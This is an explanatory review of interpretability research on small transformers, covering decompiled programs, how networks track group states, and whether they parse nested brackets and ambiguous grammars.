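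A harder version of the task allows repeated symbols but no repeated pairs of neighbours. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues decompiled the same network at two points in training. At the first point, the network matched the current symbol and the previous one separately and added the two scores. By the second, its MLP combined three neighbouring symbols into one code, and the network matched on that. Accuracy was nearly perfect both times, so nobody could have detected the change from the task or the network's performance.

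In sorting, the output format can affect the mechanism. Lindner and colleagues compiled a program that, for each number, counts how many others are smaller and moves the number to the corresponding place. The trained network writes its answer one number at a time, and attends to the smallest number larger than the one it has just written.

The language $(aa)^*$, strings with an even number of a's, requires counting modulo two. Its program looks up the position of the start marker and checks whether the current position is an even distance away. The position embeddings already number the symbols, so the network does not have to count them. During training, the strings were placed at random offsets so that every position embedding up to the maximum length was used, but the program cannot handle positions beyond that length.

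### What a match can miss

Match accuracy compares outputs on random inputs, so it can miss rare errors. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) shows this with the restricted transformers of Friedman and colleagues. One network, trained to label each number in a list with how often it occurred, scored 100% on a random test set. Given seven copies of the number 4, it answered six. Its code counted to seven correctly, but the network had no way to output seven because seven had never been an answer in training.

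Lee and colleagues then tested a similar network on all 335,922 possible inputs. It failed on 42 of them, or about one in 8,000. A program that differed from a network this rarely would easily pass a 0.9 threshold, and probably a 0.999 one.

D-RASP programs are backed by stronger evidence than matching outputs alone, because their structure comes from the network's own weights and the pruning intervenes on its computation. The last step, replacing learned parts with primitives, weakens the link between program and network in some cases. Two of the published programs passed the threshold after pruning but fell to 0.80 and 0.86 after this step. For both tasks, the program from another network stayed above 0.9.

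The retrained networks give some evidence that the programs aren't accidents of one run. After pruning, the ten networks for the most frequent letter had seven different sets of connections, but all ten yielded the same program. The networks apparently performed the same computation in different places.

### What a failure means

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues suggest that networks they couldn't decompile rely on "more entangled, non-program-like mechanisms". They consider these failures an insight into transformers, not a shortcoming of the method. This reading is hard to refute as it stands, because finding a program counts as evidence that the network runs a simple algorithm and failing to find one counts as evidence that it doesn't.

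There is some independent evidence that the difficulty isn't only that the method simplifies layer normalization. Most of the networks it had failed to decompile still needed a large share of their connections when they were pruned again with the original layer normalization restored.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues retried decompiling six networks that were almost perfect at the training lengths but failed on long inputs. They required a match only on inputs of up to 50 symbols, and succeeded with three. Those three did run something like a simple program on short inputs. The original attempts failed because the decompiled programs also had to reproduce the networks' errors on long inputs. We can learn little from other failures about how networks solve a task, because those networks hadn't learned theirs. The addition network, for example, got only 50% of the training-length problems right.

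The expectation that *only* generalizing networks will decompile is easier to test, and it has exceptions. Among the networks retrained from different seeds, at least three decompiled without reaching 90% on long inputs. Two of them were trained on a task where none of the ten networks generalized. They may have narrowly missed the cutoff, but decompiling and generalizing don't coincide perfectly.

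The most serious challenge comes from five languages on which the networks scored 100% at every tested length and still resisted decompilation:

- binary strings that never contain 000;
- brackets nested at most three deep;
- $(aaaa)^*$, strings whose length is a multiple of four;
- $(abab)^*$;
- a version of the flip-flop.

The theory gives a reason to expect trouble with the flip-flop, which has no C-RASP program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues suspect that the perfect score reflects a test set without especially hard cases. The lack of a program can't explain the result for the brackets. The method succeeded for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12, and replacing the 4 with a 3 in the inequality above gives a correct program for depth 3. For $(aaaa)^*$, a program could compare positions as the one for $(aa)^*$ does. Short programs exist for both languages, so either these networks learned something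 else or the method missed what they learned.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss a short program if the layer normalization can't be linearized. They consider this uncommon because linearization tends to work for networks that generalize. But failed linearization was the obstacle for all five of these languages, which are more than a third of the formal languages on which the networks generalized.

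To measure how often the method misses a program, researchers could run it on networks known to contain one. Tracr's networks would be too easy because they have no layer normalization. Harder cases could come from *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), which compiles RASP programs with Tracr and then translates them into transformers whose weights are distributed like those of trained networks.

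A researcher could also test the depth-3 network directly by overwriting its average of opening and closing brackets with the average from a string of a different depth, while leaving the layer normalization intact. If the predicted next symbols then changed as the inequalities require, the network would be running the short program, and the failed decompilation would be a false negative.

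## How do networks track a changing state?

Recurrent networks track a state by updating it one step at a time. While learning, they pass through partial solutions that researchers haven't found in ordinary transformers. Transformers that learn to track a state usually don't update it step by step. Some combine the updates in growing groups, and some first compute an easy feature such as parity. Many small transformers never get beyond such a feature.

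The standard test is the word problem for a group of reorderings. For example, three cups, A, B and C, start in a row. Each update is one of the six ways to reorder three places, and the network has to output the current order of the cups after each one. If the updates are "swap the first two places" and then "swap the last two", the order goes from ABC to BAC to BCA. The order at any point is the product of the updates so far. In a flip-flop, the state depends only on the last write, but here changing any one update changes every later state.

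### Shortcuts

Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the input length. Their general shortcut is the tree method from the parity example, with each position holding the combined effect of a run of consecutive updates instead of a state.

Some tasks allow even shallower solutions. One is tracking the position of someone who walks left and right along a line with a wall at each end. A fixed number of layers is enough for any number of steps, because the network only has to find the most recent contact with a wall and add up the steps since then. Liu and colleagues found attention heads in trained networks that picked out the most recent wall contact, as this construction requires.

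Researchers trained GPT-2-style transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 updates. For every automaton, including S5, the best of 20 runs predicted more than 99% of the states correctly. Memorization can't explain this, since the networks saw at most a million of the possible sequences. But training was unstable, and some runs lost accuracy as it went on.

Networks trained on parity with equally many 0s and 1s also made errors when the share of 1s changed, and they failed on inputs whose number of 1s was rare in training. We would expect these errors from a network that counts the 1s and memorizes which totals are odd. LSTMs, which can update a stored bit as they read, made no errors. This evidence comes mostly from the networks' outputs, and Liu and colleagues don't claim that their networks use the constructions in their proofs.

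### Four candidate algorithms

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Belinda Li, Carl Guo and Jacob Andreas looked inside transformers that had learned the word problem. They first described four algorithms a transformer might use and predicted what patching and probing would show for each.

The main patching experiment uses two sequences that differ only in the first update, so that every later state differs too. The researchers run the network on one sequence and, at a chosen layer, overwrite the activations at the first $t$ positions with those from a run on the other. If the final answer switches, the information about the first update was still in those $t$ positions at that layer. Otherwise, it had already moved to later positions.

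Two of the algorithms treat parity separately. A reordering is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps to produce, and even otherwise. The parity of the running product depends only on how many updates were odd, so computing it is the same as the bit-string parity task, which a fixed number of layers can solve by counting.

| Algorithm | How it works | Positions to restore to switch the answer | State probe | Parity probe |
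|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One update per layer, from left to right | One more with each layer | Correct for one more position per layer | Improves with the state, or not at all |
| Parallel | All states within a fixed number of layers, via parity for S3 | Any prefix in early layers, none later | Perfect after those layers | Perfect after those layers |
| Associative | Merges stretches that double in length | Twice as many with each layer | Correct for twice as many positions per layer | Improves with the state, or not at all |
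| Parity-associative | Parity in parallel, the rest by merging | Twice as many with each layer, but later layers restore everything except parity | Correct for twice as many positions per layer | Perfect after a few layers |

The table below shows the associative algorithm applied to eight updates. An entry such as 3–6 stands for the combined effect of updates 3 to 6.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
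|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–5 | 3–6 | 4–7 | 5–8 |
| After layer 3 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–5 | 1–6 | 1–7 | 1–8 |

In layer 1, each position merges its entry with the one directly to its left. In layer 2, it merges with the entry two places to the left, and in layer 3, with the entry four places to the left. A position with nothing that far to the left keeps its current entry. After three layers, every position holds the combined effect of all updates up to that point in the sequence, which is the state. A hundred updates would take seven layers, because $2^7 = 128$, while the sequential algorithm would take 99.

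The same table explains the signatures. After layer 2, a state probe should succeed at positions 1 to 4 but fail at position 6, because position 6 holds only the effect of updates 3 to 6, which doesn't determine the state. In layer 3, the last position gets its information about update 1 from position 4. Restoring positions 1 to 3 after layer 2 therefore doesn't change the final answer, but also restoring position 4 switches it.

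### Two mechanisms for one task

Li, Guo and Andreas trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of various sizes on a million sequences of 100 updates for S3, the reorderings of three objects, and another million for S5, the reorderings of five. Pythia is a family of open language models built for research, and most experiments started with a 160-million-parameter version already trained on ordinary text.

On both S3 and S5, some of the trained models showed the associative signature and others showed the parity-associative one. Probing and patching gave matching classifications. The team found no sign of the sequential or the parallel algorithm, even though a parallel solution exists for S3. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) likewise found no layer-by-layer updating in language models that track the contents of boxes.

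Attention patterns supported the distinction between parity-associative and associative models. In the early layers of parity-associative models, some heads attended mainly to odd updates. One such head in an S3 model did so significantly at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, whereas no head in the associative models exceeded 6%. Inside parity-associative S3 models, the six states formed a triangular prism, with parity along one axis and three clusters around it. For S5, a three-dimensional view of one model separated the states by parity and roughly by the location of one object, but left many states undistinguished.

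Li, Guo and Andreas call their signatures "necessary, but not sufficient". A pattern that doubles with each layer rules out updating the state one step at a time, but it doesn't show how the network merges two stretches of input. The attention patterns formed a tree with redundant branches, and the part of the parity-associative algorithm that handles everything except parity seemed to rely on heuristics or memorization.

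Associative models generally stayed accurate on longer inputs than parity-associative models did. In associative models, accuracy on parity and on the full state fell at the same length, while parity-associative models kept getting the parity right after they had begun to get the state wrong. A learned scan is still more fragile than one built into the architecture. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) describes a network with a built-in scan that kept a very low error rate on S5 well beyond the training length, unlike GPT-2 and Mamba.

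Changing only the order of the training data could change which mechanism a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative algorithms. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained on text and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. Model size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned.

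A preliminary training task could change which algorithm a model learned. When Li, Guo and Andreas first trained models to predict parity, the models went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, including pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have learned the associative one. To steer models towards the associative algorithm, they generated documents whose "words" were reorderings of three objects, with each topic favouring certain words. Models that first learned to predict the next word in these documents always learned the associative algorithm. Predicting words drawn uniformly at random did not have this effect.

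### Subgroups, cosets and quotients

Parity is a coarse summary of the state. In *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, Zhang and Li (2026) investigated which summaries networks learn across many groups. Their results depend on three definitions, which the three cups can illustrate.

A subgroup is a set of reorderings that includes "do nothing" and that you can't leave by combining or undoing its members. The three rotations of the row form a subgroup, if we count "do nothing" as a rotation. So do "do nothing" and "swap the last two places". A subgroup $H$ divides the states into classes of equal size called cosets. The coset of a state $q$ is

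$$Hq = \{hq : h \in H\}$$

where $hq$ means applying $h$ first and then $q$. Starting from ABC, the two subgroups give these cosets:

| Subgroup | Cosets | What the coset determines |
|---|---|---|
| The three rotations | {ABC, BCA, CAB}, {ACB, BAC, CBA} | Parity |
| "Do nothing" and "swap the last two places" | {ABC, ACB}, {BAC, CAB}, {BCA, CBA} | The location of cup A |

Both summaries can be updated one step at a time. For example, if A is in first place and the update swaps the first two places, A moves to second place.

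The parity of two consecutive stretches of updates can be worked out from the parity of each, so two odd stretches make an even one. The final position of a single item can't be worked out in the same way. Suppose item A starts in first place and the first stretch moves it to third. If we know only that the second stretch moves whatever starts in first place to second, we can't tell where A ends up, because we don't know where that stretch moves the item in third place.

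Mathematicians call a subgroup normal if its cosets can be merged in this way. The cosets then form a smaller group, called a quotient. A scan can run on quotient classes alone, but not on the location of a single cup.

### What small transformers retain

Zhang and Li trained four-layer transformers with about three million parameters on sequences of 100 updates, drawn at random from the whole group. The networks gave the exact state for the first few positions and then settled at a lower, steady accuracy. From there on, their outputs identified a class of states but spread the probability almost evenly within it. If each class has $f$ members, this implies

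$$A_{\text{exact}} \approx \frac{A_{\text{class}}}{f}$$

with no parameter to fit.

One example is A4, the group of the 12 even reorderings of four objects. There are three ways to split four objects into two pairs, and each member of A4 either leaves these three splits alone or rotates them. This sorts the 12 states into three classes of four. From position 17 onwards, one network identified the class 99.96% of the time and the exact state 24.98% of the time, close to the 24.99% given by the formula.

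| Group | States | Class size $f$ | Predicted accuracy within the class | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetries of a square (D4) | 8 | 2 | 50% | 49.95–50.05% |
| S3 | 6 | 3 | 33.33% | 33.32–33.39% |
| A4 | 12 | 4 | 25% | 25.00–25.02% |
| SL(2,3) | 24 | 8 | 12.5% | 12.45–12.49% |
| S4 | 24 | 12 | 8.33% | 8.30–8.36% |
| S5 | 120 | 60 | 1.67% | 1.65–1.66% |

SL(2,3), a group of two-by-two matrices, has as many states as S4 and as many classes as A4. Accuracy on it matches neither group's, because its classes are a different size from theirs.

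The division by $f$ is unsurprising, since a guess among $f$ equally likely states is right $1/f$ of the time. It is more informative that the networks identified the classes of the abelianization, the finest quotient in which the order of the updates doesn't matter. For S3, S4 and S5, these classes are the even and odd permutations. Zhang and Li also clustered states by the similarity of the networks' average outputs, without specifying a subgroup. In 38 of 41 saved transformers, the clusters matched the abelianization classes exactly, and in the other three each state formed its own cluster.

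They proved that $1/f$ is also the long-run limit for any predictor that has only the number of times each update occurred. Let $C_t$ be the best accuracy such a predictor can reach after $t$ random updates from a finite group. It never falls below $1/f$, and it exceeds $1/f$ by an amount that shrinks towards zero:

$$C_t \le \frac{1 + (f-1)\,\varepsilon_t}{f}, \qquad \varepsilon_t = \sqrt{(t+3)\cdot 2^{-(t+1)}}$$

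The limit for A4 is already below 25.7% after 17 updates. The trained networks behaved much like such a predictor. Shuffling the earlier updates hardly changed their outputs beyond the first few positions.

Results on two groups used as controls fit this account. In the group of additions modulo 8, order never matters, and a network of the same design tracked the full state with 99.26% accuracy. A5, the group of the 60 even reorderings of five objects, has no quotient that keeps only part of the information about the state, and the transformers performed at chance on it.

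These networks did much worse than those of Li, Guo and Andreas, and depth may be part of the reason. Zhang and Li trained versions of Pythia with 3, 4, 7 and 12 layers on S3. After 10,000 training steps, the median length up to which accuracy stayed at 98% was 6.5, 9, 15 and 39, respectively. This length grew with depth but fell short of a perfect scan with one merge per layer, which would reach 8 positions with three layers, 16 with four and 128 with seven. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) also found that small transformers answering without written steps track only a limited prefix, whose length depends on depth.

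Seven of the eight 12-layer models learned parity first, which matches the earlier result for Pythia models that start from random weights. The evidence for the associative algorithm on S5 is weaker. Zhang and Li found no sign of it in 108 narrower S5 networks with 4, 8 or 12 layers.

### What recurrent networks pass through

Recurrent networks of similar size learned more of the task, and learned it differently. Zhang and Li trained three LSTMs and three GRUs, a related recurrent design, on A5. All six spent part of their training at an accuracy of about one third. During this stage, they tracked the locations of two of the five objects, which left three possible even arrangements of the others. On average, 97% of their wrong answers still put the two tracked objects in the right places. All six then learned to track the full arrangement almost perfectly, although one later lost this ability.

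A network can update one object's location after each permutation, but it can't combine the locations computed from two separate stretches of input, because the corresponding subgroup isn't normal. One LSTM trained on S5, the group of permutations of five objects, seemed to learn one object at a time. Its accuracy plateaued near 1/24, 1/6 and 1/2, the levels we would expect from tracking one, two and three objects, before it tracked all five. Three GRUs learned the permutation's parity first, then the location of one object, then that of a second.

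Zhang and Li found no non-normal stage in any standard transformer, including five S5 runs that they checked every 50 training steps. One modified transformer, whose last layer's output at each position feeds back into the first layer at the next position, had such a stage. The stage reappeared when they repeated the run with the same random seed, but not with other seeds.

Recurrent networks don't always succeed. At a higher learning rate, the GRUs failed on A5 and learned only parity on S5. Still, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, found a similar gap when they turned the task into computer code. Linear recurrent networks capable of state tracking did well, while transformers failed.

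To test whether the A5 networks used the locations of the two objects, Zhang and Li swapped part of the hidden state between sequences. They averaged the hidden states for each of the 20 classes and found the directions in which these averages differed. Three directions were enough in four of the networks, and seven in the other two. For pairs of sequences from different classes, they replaced the first sequence's hidden-state components in these directions at position 50 with those from the second. The network then continued reading the rest of the first sequence.

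Over the next 50 positions, 90.0% to 99.9% of the predictions followed the swapped-in class. When Zhang and Li swapped everything except these directions, 89.1% to 99.9% followed the original class. The intervention therefore transferred a state that the network kept updating.

In the networks with three directions, the 20 averages lay almost exactly at the corners of a regular dodecahedron. The rotations of a dodecahedron form the group A5, and each update moved the averages approximately as one of these rotations would. Individual hidden states were less regular and did not rotate rigidly.

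### Prediction or description?

The associative algorithm is the best case of advance prediction. Theorists had proposed it before researchers looked for it inside trained models, and the evidence fits it well. But nobody seems to have proposed the parity-associative algorithm beforehand. Li, Guo and Andreas found the same two mechanisms for solvable groups such as S3 and non-solvable ones such as S5, so the distinction that matters most in theory made no visible difference.

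Group theory gives the value $1/f$ for Zhang and Li's transformers before training, but only by assuming that the network ignores the order of updates. The theorem doesn't explain why training leads there, and the assumption can fail without any change to the group. When the only updates on D4 were a quarter-turn and a flip, three parities determined the full state: the number of turns, the number of flips, and the number of flips at even positions. Transformers in one training setup then tracked the state almost perfectly, and Zhang and Li could read these parities from them with probes. Predicting the mechanism therefore requires knowing the distribution of updates as well as the group.

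Theory can sometimes predict the order of learning too. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) proved that certain two-layer networks learn a group one irreducible representation at a time. These representations are the basic ways of writing a group as matrices, much as frequencies are the basic parts of a sound. The input encoding gives each representation a score, and the scores determine the order in which the networks learn them. But when Zhang and Li gave transformers an encoding with equal scores for the parts of a combined group, the networks learned one part fully and only the parity of the other.

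Group theory can also describe the same behaviour in several ways. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) notes that researchers disagreed about networks trained on group multiplication. One team described a circuit built on matrix representations, and another described the circuit in terms of quotients.

The theory mostly describes the recurrent networks' stages after the fact. S5 has 156 subgroups, and the theory doesn't determine which of them a network will pass through. Zhang and Li preregistered a prediction that at least three of five new LSTMs would have a stage with a particular kind of two-element subgroup. Only one did, although nine of the thirteen stages they later identified in the five runs were non-normal. In the LSTM that did, swapping the hidden state transferred the class every time, but the updates did not act on it as the consistent set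 of linear maps that Zhang and Li had predicted.

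## How do transformers handle nesting and copying?

Transformers can handle nested brackets and copying without a stack or a tape, by looking up the one earlier symbol that matters. When a grammar is ambiguous and a single lookup isn't enough, their activations contain much of what a parser would compute. Researchers have mostly not tested whether transformers use this information as a parser would.

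The two textbook mechanisms for context-free languages are a stack and a table. A stack is enough when each symbol determines the next step, as with brackets. With an ambiguous grammar, a stack machine would have to guess which rule applies. A parser can avoid guessing by filling in a table of which grammatical units could have produced each stretch of the string. For context-sensitive tasks such as copying, the textbook machine moves back and forth along a tape.

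### Stacks or counters?

Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, looked for stacks in one-layer transformers. They trained these networks to predict which symbols could come next in strings with one, two, four or six types of bracket. Each type had to balance on its own, but different types could cross, so "([)]" was valid. They then trained probes to read each type's current nesting depth from the network's activations. The probes were accurate, while control probes trained on randomized depths did little better than guessing.

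"Stack" overstates the finding, because the probes couldn't have distinguished a stack from a counter on these languages. With a single type of bracket, a stack is just a counter. Six types that may cross need only six counters, because the order in which brackets of different types opened doesn't matter.

Tiwari and colleagues did not claim that the networks used the depths. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* tested whether they did by removing the probe's main direction from the activations. The share of strings that the network predicted correctly at every position fell to almost zero, while removing random directions had no effect. This measure is strict, because a network with an independent 90% chance of being right at each position would get all 50 positions right in only 0.5% of strings.

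The experiment also edited only the final activations, which go straight to the output. It therefore shows that the output step uses the depth, but not how the network computes it. The output step's use of depth is unsurprising, since a closing bracket is allowed exactly when the depth of its type is above zero.

### Looking up the matching bracket

When several types of bracket must nest properly, the network has to find the last unmatched opening bracket to know which type may close. Two layers can do this, at least up to a fixed depth. The first computes the depth at every position by averaging, and the second attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. After "([]{}", for example, the depth is 1. The "[" and the "{" both opened at depth 2, so the second layer skips them and attends to the "(".

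Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a mechanism much like this. They trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on brackets of 20 types, nested at most ten deep. Accuracy was at least 98.2% on closing brackets that came ten or more positions after their opening bracket. Attention in the first layer was diffuse. In the second layer of their largest networks, at least 98% of attention went to the bracket that would be on top of the stack in the textbook algorithm.

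They then blocked that one attention link. On harder versions of the task, with up to 40 types and a depth of up to 18, this lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4. Patching also showed that the second layer's attention was the critical step, since restoring the activations just before it recovered none of the lost accuracy and restoring them just after it recovered all of it.

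Probes could also decode the nesting depth from these networks, but removing the depth directions barely changed the accuracy. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the depth is decodable but not necessary. That may be too strong, because their accuracy measure covers only closing brackets and wouldn't detect whether the network could still recognize when the string may end. The network may also have used the depth before the ablation removed it. The probes read the activations from the second layer, and further interventions on the queries and keys indicated that the same information helps direct that layer's attention.

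Transformers don't always learn the lookup, either. Wen and colleagues typically didn't find it in their two-layer networks trained on brackets. Sharma and colleagues also saw some variation when they trained the same architecture on templated English sentences in which a verb has to agree with a distant subject. Blocking the link from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four runs.

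### Parsing an ambiguous string

Brackets are easy to parse because a closing bracket can belong to only one opening bracket. Natural language is harder. In "photographed the tourist with the camera", the camera may belong to the photographer or to the tourist. The inside–outside algorithm handles such cases by calculating how probable each grouping is.

Treat the phrase as three symbols: v (photographed), n (the tourist) and p (with the camera). Suppose the grammar has these rules:

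| Rule | Probability |
|---|---|
| S → X p | 0.9 |
| S → v Y | 0.1 |
| X → v n | 0.2 |
| Y → n p | 0.8 |

S is the whole phrase, and X and Y are the two competing groups. X and Y can also expand into other strings, which account for the rest of their probability.

The inside pass works from short stretches to long ones. The inside probability $\alpha(A,i,j)$ is the chance that unit $A$ produces exactly the symbols from position $i$ to position $j$. For a longer stretch, the algorithm tries every rule and every place to split:

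$$\alpha(A,i,j) = \sum_{A \to BC}\;\sum_{m=i}^{j-1} P(A \to BC)\,\alpha(B,i,m)\,\alpha(C,m+1,j)$$

In the example, X produces "v n" with probability 0.2 and Y produces "n p" with probability 0.8. On this evidence alone, the tourist seems to have the camera. The whole phrase has probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26.

The outside pass goes back down from the whole string and calculates how well each group fits its surroundings. X needs the rule S → X p, so its outside probability is 0.9. Y needs S → v Y, which gives 0.1. Multiplying inside by outside and dividing by 0.26 gives the probability of each grouping:

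| Group | Inside | Outside | Product | Probability of the grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: photographed the tourist | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 69% |
| Y: the tourist with the camera | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 31% |

The same calculation can predict a missing symbol. If the last symbol is hidden, the outside pass gives a value to every symbol that could appear there, and dividing each value by their sum gives that symbol's probability.

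### Predicting hidden words

Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023), in *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, proved that no method can predict hidden words better than the inside–outside algorithm if a grammar with rule probabilities generated the text. They also built a transformer that runs the algorithm. Each layer handles stretches of words of one length, going from shortest to longest and then back, so a sentence of $L$ words takes $2L-1$ layers. For a grammar estimated from English news text, with about 1,600 kinds of unit, a 25-word sentence would take 49 layers with 1,600 attention heads each. BERT, the best-known model trained to fill in hidden words, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

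An approximate version tracks only the most frequent units and compresses them, so it needs just 15 heads per layer. The number of layers stays about the same. The F1 score of its parses, which penalizes both missing and wrong groups, is 71%, down from 79%.

To see what trained networks do, Zhao and colleagues generated text from the English grammar and trained BERT-style models on it. Because the text was generated by choosing rules at random, it had no meaning that the models could use as a clue to structure. A linear probe recovered parse trees from a 12-layer model with an F1 of 71%, compared with 82% for the inside–outside algorithm and less than 41% for a probe on the model's input embeddings. Other probes predicted how probable each grouping of words was. A small neural network's predictions correlated with the algorithm's values at 0.93 for two-word groups and 0.77 for ten-word groups.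 For a linear probe, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.51.

These models therefore contain much of what the algorithm computes, but the experiments didn't test whether they use it. They also can't all be running the construction, because a model with only three layers predicted hidden words as well as the 12-layer one, and its parse trees were almost as good, with an F1 of 70%. The optimality theorem doesn't show whether they run the algorithm either, since any method that arrives at the same probabilities achieves the same loss.

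### GPT-2 on harder grammars

English grammar may also be too easy a test. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, report that transformers with about 100,000 parameters can learn it. They designed much more ambiguous grammars with seven levels. The hardest ones have only three symbols at each level below the root. Every symbol above the bottom level expands into two or three symbols from the next level down. The resulting strings consist of a few hundred 1s, 2s and 3s, and even someone who knew the rules would need to write out the steps to check one.

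They trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, to predict the next symbol in 4.9 billion symbols of such text. The models could complete unfinished strings, mostly without breaking the rules. They couldn't have memorized the answers, because the grammars allow far too many strings.

The training data did not include the hidden symbols at the upper levels, but linear probes could read them from the last layer. In the hardest grammar, a probe identified the symbol just below the root with 94% accuracy in a model that encodes relative positions, compared with 69% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. The location of the information is more telling than the accuracy. The activations at a group's last position and the positions right next to it were enough to identify the group's symbol.

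The network stores information about each group at the group's end, where a table-filling parser would need it. Suppose one group ends at position 40 and the next runs from 41 to 60. To combine them into a larger group, the network at position 60 has to read what it stored at position 40. Allen-Zhu and Li looked for this pattern in the network's attention, after subtracting each head's average attention at each distance. The remaining attention went mainly from the ends of groups to the nearest earlier ends of groups. They take this as strong evidence that the models mimic dynamic programming, which solves small pieces once and reuses the results. They don't claim to have identified a particular algorithm, since a parser can fill in the table in a huge number of orders.

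One of their own comparisons weakens the argument from attention. They trained a variant whose heads can't respond to the input at all. Each head takes a plain average over a fixed number of preceding symbols, from 1 for the shortest window to 255 for the longest, so it can't single out the ends of groups. On the hardest grammar, this variant matched the true next-symbol probabilities better than the standard GPT-2 design did:

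| Model | Divergence from the true probabilities | Probe accuracy just below the root |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-2, absolute positions | 0.0046 | 85.9% |
| Fixed averages only | 0.0011 | 93.5% |
| Relative positions | 0.0004 | 93.5% |

Attention that depends on the input helps, as the last row shows. But a network can learn most of the task without the attention pattern that looked like evidence of a parser, and the grammar symbols can be read from it just as well. Such a network might still fill in a parsing table in another way, such as by having its MLPs write information only at the ends of groups. Probes and attention maps can't show whether it does. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained each model only once, so nobody knows how much the mechanism varies between runs.

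### Learning the grammar level by level

*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside–Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) uses a grammar simple enough that one can calculate in advance how well a network should do at each stage of learning. The grammar has three levels of rules and eight symbols per level. Every symbol expands into a pair or a triple, and a quarter of all possible pairs and triples are grammatical. Transformers had to predict the last symbol of a string. The test strings used only triples, as do about one in 8,000 training strings.

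Suppose a network knows the bottom-level rules and knows that the string ends in a triple. On average, two of the eight symbols can complete that triple, so the expected loss is about ln 2, or 0.69. If the network can't tell whether the string ends in a triple or a pair, it has to divide its probability between the two cases. The right answer then gets only half the probability it should, unless it would complete a pair as well, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected loss rises to

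$$\ln 2 + \tfrac{3}{4}\ln 2 \approx 1.21$$

During training, the loss levelled off first near the higher value and then near the lower one. It later fell to the value Parley had calculated for an inside–outside algorithm given two levels of rules, and finally to the value for one given all three.

To detect that the string ends in a triple, a network should first recognize the group before it. Linear probes could first read that group's hidden symbol at this stage. The symbols needed for later stages became readable when the loss reached those stages, with the highest-level symbol last.

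The order in which information appears across the layers is also consistent with an inside pass followed by an outside pass. In fully trained 6- and 12-layer networks, the probe for the highest-level symbol reached its full accuracy around the middle layer, while a probe for the answer kept improving through the second half. Networks trained only on triples, where the grouping is never in doubt, didn't need the two passes. Three layers were enough, and each added one level of the grammar. With mixed groupings, Parley couldn't get a three-layer network to reach the final loss.

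This evidence is stronger than that from probes alone. The loss depends on what the network predicts, so the plateaus show that information from higher levels affects the output, but not that it does so through the directions the probes found. They also don't identify the algorithm, because any algorithm that used the same rules equally well would reach the same loss. A researcher could settle the matter by overwriting the highest-level symbol in the middle layer with another one and checking whether the predicted last symbol changes as the grammar requires.

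### The cost of recognizing every context-free language

Transformers can handle nested brackets with a fixed number of layers. Shunyu Yao and colleagues proved in 2021 that attention can handle any number of bracket types nested up to a fixed depth. A later construction by Daichi Hayakawa and Issei Sato removes the limit on nesting depth for transformers with a fixed number of layers and log precision. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues, 2026) extends the bounded case to a class of grammars without recursion. Its transformer attends purely by position and needs a number of layers proportional to the number of levels in the grammar. The number of neurons grows with the number of possible tree shapes, which can be large. Parley's grammar, which falls outside the class the paper covers, has 1,872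 shapes with only three levels.

Context-free languages in general are harder because they include all regular languages, and fixed-depth transformers can't recognize all of those unless TC0 = NC1. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) prove in *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* that transformers with averaging hard attention and log precision can recognize every context-free language if they can repeat some of their layers and use padding. Padding is a row of blank symbols after the input that serves as workspace.

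The number of repetitions grows only with the logarithm of the string's length $N$, even though a parse tree can be almost as deep as the string is long, as with deeply nested brackets. Building such a tree one level at a time would take about $N$ repetitions. But every tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces of at most half the original size. The transformer can cut the tree there and check the part below the cut in parallel with the rest of the tree, which now has a gap. It then cuts each piece again, so about $\log N$ repetitions are enough.

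The gaps increase the room this requires. A stretch with a gap has four endpoints, so there are about $N^4$ possible stretches, each with about $N^2$ places to make the next cut. The transformer cannot identify in advance which combinations belong to a valid parse, so it needs room for all $N^6$. Jerad and colleagues found constructions that need less room for languages with an unambiguous grammar, where every string has at most one parse. "Linear" in the table means that each rule contains at most one symbol that can expand further, as in the usual grammar for palindromes.

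| Context-free languages | Repetitions of the layers | Padding symbols | Padding for 100 input symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $\log N$ | $N^6$ | a trillion |
| Unambiguous | $\log^2 N$ | $N^3$ | a million |
| Unambiguous and linear | $\log N$ | $N^2$ | 10,000 |

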